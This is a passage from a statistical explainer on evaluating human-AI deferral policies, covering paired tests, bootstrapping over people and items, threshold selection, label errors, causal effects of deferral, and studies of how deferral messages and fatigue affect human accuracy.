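Allocation accuracy is less certain because only the 35 decisive items count towards it. The policy's 83% has a standard error of 6 points. The policy sent 6 of the 10 only-human items to the human, and that share has a standard error of 15 points.

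### Comparing policies in pairs

Two policies tested on the same items can differ in accuracy only on the decisive items they allocate differently, so the other items provide no evidence about which policy is better.

Suppose the policy that scores 85% defers the same 20 images as the policy that scores 84%, plus 10 more. Of those 10, only the human gets two right, only the AI gets one right, and on the other seven both are right or both are wrong. The two policies' results then differ on only three images, and the 1-point difference in accuracy has a standard error of 1.7 points. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate samples would give a standard error of 5.1 points.

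The usual test for such pairs, McNemar's test, calculates how often a fair coin would split the differing items at least as unevenly. A split of two to one is no evidence of a difference. Even the 84% policy's lead over the AI alone is uncertain, since it comes from 6 images gained and 2 lost. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, 29% of the time.

If the same pattern held in a larger sample, a paired test would need about 2,300 images to detect the 1-point difference with 80% probability. With separate samples, each policy would need about 20,000 images.

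Testing many policies at many coverages also produces some differences by chance. Palomba and colleagues ran 665 tests across seven deferral systems and five datasets. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, they required a p-value below 0.000075 in each test.

### Resampling people and items

When many people answer the same items, the results depend on both which people took part and which items they saw. In the image study of Fügener and colleagues, the average accuracy of the 149 people working alone has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points from the choice of people. The AI's 77% accuracy has a standard error of about 4.2 points from the choice of images. Recruiting another thousand people would reduce only the first error.

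A two-way bootstrap accounts for sampling error from both people and items. The researcher randomly redraws the participants and the items, allowing repeats in both, and recalculates the score from the answers those people gave to those items. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the scores gives the standard error. Each person's answers have to stay together, because someone who is careless on one item is probably careless on others. Agarwal and colleagues used this method when they estimated how people's accuracy varies with the AI's probability.

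A statistical model with separate terms for people and items serves a similar purpose. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) used one in a study of 259 clinicians who treated patients from a set of only 45 cases. On the decisions where the AI was likely to mislead them, clinicians were right 62% of the time working alone (confidence interval 47% to 75%) and 50% of the time when shown the AI's wrong predictions (36% to 65%). The drop is significant (p < 0.001) even though the intervals overlap heavily, because much of the uncertainty in each figure comes from how hard the cases happened to be, which affects both figures alike and largely cancels in the comparison.

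The bootstrap doesn't remove bias, such as the slight bias Zhou and colleagues found in the area under the risk-coverage curve for small samples.

### The highest point of a curve

Picking the best point on a team curve using the test data overstates what the policy can do. In the earlier example, a human and an AI are each right 80% of the time, independently, on indistinguishable items, so the true curve is flat at 80%.

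In a test set of 100 items, about 32 will be decisive. As the items pass to the human one by one, each decisive item is equally likely to raise or lower the score by one point. The curve's peak is on average about 4 points above the AI's score at the start, so a researcher who reported the peak would claim a 4-point gain from a policy that chooses at random. With 10,000 items, the false gain would still be about 0.4 points. The same kind of luck raises the hindsight oracle's score by a larger amount.

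The remedy is to choose the threshold on separate validation data and score only that threshold on the test data. The test score is an unbiased estimate for the chosen threshold, which may be slightly worse than the true best one. Palomba and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training, 10% to set thresholds for nine target coverages, and 20% for testing. But they featured the most accurate of the seven systems on each dataset, which inflates that system's score in the same way as choosing the highest point on a curve.

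Agarwal and colleagues separated the people as well, by testing their policies on new participants.

Separate data helps only if it resembles the items the policy will later be used on. In the ultrasound study, the joint systems needed more readings by doctors to do well at unfamiliar hospitals, so with a threshold set at the original centres they would have deferred to doctors too rarely.

### Wrong labels

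A wrong label can make a tie look like a decisive item. In this example, a photograph shows a malamute but its label is "husky":

| Human's answer | AI's answer | True outcome | Outcome according to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | husky | both wrong | only the AI right |
| malamute | husky | only the human right | only the AI right |
| malamute | wolf | only the human right | both wrong |
| malamute | malamute | both right | both wrong |

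The item in the first row is wrongly counted as decisive. A policy that gave this photograph to the human would lose a point, although the choice made no difference. The item in the second row is decisive, but the wrong party is scored as correct. The third row has a decisive item that isn't counted as one.

When a human and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so a wrong label can't create a decisive item but can reverse which of them is scored as correct. If the running example consisted of yes-or-no questions and 5% of the labels were wrong at random, the 84% policy's measured regret would rise on average from 6 points to about 7.2. Even a policy that allocated every item perfectly would have a measured regret of 1.75 points. The 84% policy's measured lead over the AI alone would shrink from 4 points to 3.6, because random errors at a rate $e$ multiply every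 difference in accuracy between policies by $1-2e$ on average.

Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 of their fact-checking statements. They disagreed with the label on three and could not decide on three others. If 6% of the labels are wrong at random, the best policy's measured lead of 1.6 points over the AI corresponds to a true lead of about 1.8.

Labelling errors are unlikely to be random, because ambiguous items are harder both to label and to answer. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, where the task was to say whether an animal was present. In a random sample of 400 training images, they found three wrongly labelled as containing an animal, usually because it had just left the frame. At that rate, which is under 1%, their roughly 150,000 test images would include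 about 1,100 wrong labels, but their AI deferred only 1,297 images. Wrong labels could therefore be common among the deferred images even if they are rare overall.

Researchers with little money for relabelling can start with the items on which the human and the AI disagree. Regret depends only on the labels of these items, because when the two give the same answer, it is equally right or wrong whichever of them is assigned the item.

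### The causal effect of deferring

Palomba and colleagues describe deferral in the language of medical trials, with deferring an item to the human as the treatment. Each item has two potential outcomes, one if the human answers and one if the AI answers. If $h_i$ is 1 when the human is right on item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $a_i$ is the same for the AI, the effect of deferring the item is $h_i - a_i$. This is +1 if only the human is right, −1 if only the AI is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

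In a drug trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Deferral is easier to study, because the AI can usually answer the deferred items too. The average effect on the $n_1$ deferred items is then simply

$$\text{effect on deferred items} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\ \text{deferred}}(h_i-a_i)$$

In the running example, the human gets 6 of the 20 deferred items right that the AI would get wrong, and 2 wrong that the AI would get right, so the causal effect of deferral on those items is 20 percentage points. Multiplying this by the 20% deferral rate gives the 4-point gain in team accuracy over the AI alone. Palomba and colleagues prove this relation in general. It lets anyone who knows the deferral rate and the AI's accuracy convert between team accuracy and the causal effect, so Palomba and colleagues go too far when they claim that the effect can't be determined from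 team accuracy.

On the CIFAR-10H photographs, the effect on deferred items was 1.9 points when the system deferred everything and 26.5 points when it deferred only a tenth, which converts to about 2.7 points of team accuracy. On photographs of galaxies, the effect was negative at coverages below 70%, and the gains at 80% and 90% were not significant after correction for the number of tests.

These calculations need the human's answers only on deferred items, which a working system records anyway. The same data can be used to estimate the effect of deferral for particular groups of people. On one chest X-ray task, deferring a fifth of the images raised accuracy on the deferred images of men by 26 points, while the effect for women was smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral helped men but not women, but to support that conclusion they would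 need to test whether the two effects differ.

Calculating regret also requires the human's answers on items left with the AI. Without them, the records in the running example would show the 6 gains and 2 losses, but not the 4 images left with the AI that only the human would have got right. If the AI's answers on deferred items are missing too, Palomba and colleagues compare items just above and just below the deferral threshold, which gives the effect of deferral only for items near the threshold.

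All this assumes that the result on one item doesn't depend on what happens to the others. Palomba and colleagues leave the influence of deferral on human behaviour to future work. Anyone who draws a team curve from recorded answers similarly assumes that people would give the same answers if the AI had selected their items and told them so.

### Telling people that the AI declined

Bondi and colleagues tested that assumption with 198 online participants. Their AI deferred about 1% of the camera images, which would reduce the number people review in a month from more than 100,000 to about 1,000. Each participant judged 80 deferred images, half of which the AI had got wrong. With each image, participants saw either no message, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both the note and the prediction. The table shows their accuracy, with the right-hand column calculated from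 the published averages.

| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Deferral not mentioned** | 58.4% | about 56% |
| **Deferral mentioned** | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points when its prediction stayed hidden (p < 0.001). Bondi and colleagues suggest that people expected a difficult image and concentrated harder, though the study didn't measure how long they took. In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, which fits this explanation.

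Showing people the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy. When they weren't told about the deferral, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points and a right one raised it by only 5.1. People already tended to agree with the AI on the images it got right, so its right predictions could raise accuracy less than its wrong ones could lower it.

With 1% of images deferred, a 3.5-point change moves team accuracy by less than 0.04 points. At the running example's 20% deferral rate, the same change would move it by 0.7 points, a noticeable part of the policy's 4-point gain. The comparison is also weakened because every participant saw all four kinds of message, so people who saw no message on one image knew that an AI was deferring others. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the result would hold for other datasets or for experts.

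Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found no such effect. Their AI passed on the distorted photographs that it estimated people would classify better than it could. Participants who knew this classified 84.5% of them correctly, compared with 83.7% for those who didn't. With 196 people in three groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +5 percentage points, which includes the effect Bondi and colleagues found.

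A third group classified randomly chosen photographs and scored 67.1%. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the other groups' higher accuracy to those participants' greater confidence in their own ability. But the AI had picked photographs that people find easy, which would raise both accuracy and confidence.

The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues reacted differently. They decided whether hospital patients with acute breathing failure needed antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, one treatment for each of three possible causes. Each clinician treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. For 134 of the clinicians, the system withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, and displayed the message that the model "defers to you". The other 125 saw all the predictions. On the decisions for which the system would withhold a prediction, the results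 were:

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| **AI's predictions shown** | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| **AI defers** | 55% | 42% | 41% |

A researcher using the clinicians' unaided answers would have predicted a miss rate of 31% for needed treatments after a deferral. The clinicians missed 42%, a significant increase. The 7-point fall in overall accuracy was not significant. Every clinician had ticked a box confirming that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient, but some may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent. Others may have given more thought to the conditions for which the AI showed a prediction.

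The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the increase. Missed treatments were about as common among clinicians who saw the wrong predictions, which fits that explanation. The increase was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

### Accuracy that drifts

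People's accuracy can also change during a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also reports nine CIFAR-10H annotators whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session. That is weaker evidence, because CIFAR-10H had more than 2,500 annotators and a few drops of that size would occur by chance.

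When accuracy changes over time, the best attainable rule has to compare the AI's and the human's chances of being right at that moment. Mou and colleagues trained a system that adjusts its deferrals to the expert's recent record, which is available only for deferred items. The system beat standard methods in tests with simulated experts.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy that first improves with practice and then declines as workload accumulates. Under this model, each deferral affects the human's answers to later items, which breaks the assumption that items don't influence one another.

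Recorded answers can mislead even if an AI's involvement doesn't affect how people answer. Suppose someone gets 90% of the first 50 items in a session right and 80% of the next 50, although the items are equally difficult. If the researcher records the person's answers to all 100 items, their average accuracy is 85%. But under a policy that sent them only 50 items per session, their accuracy would be 90%. A curve drawn from the recorded answers would therefore understate the team's accuracy at that coverage by about 2.5 points.
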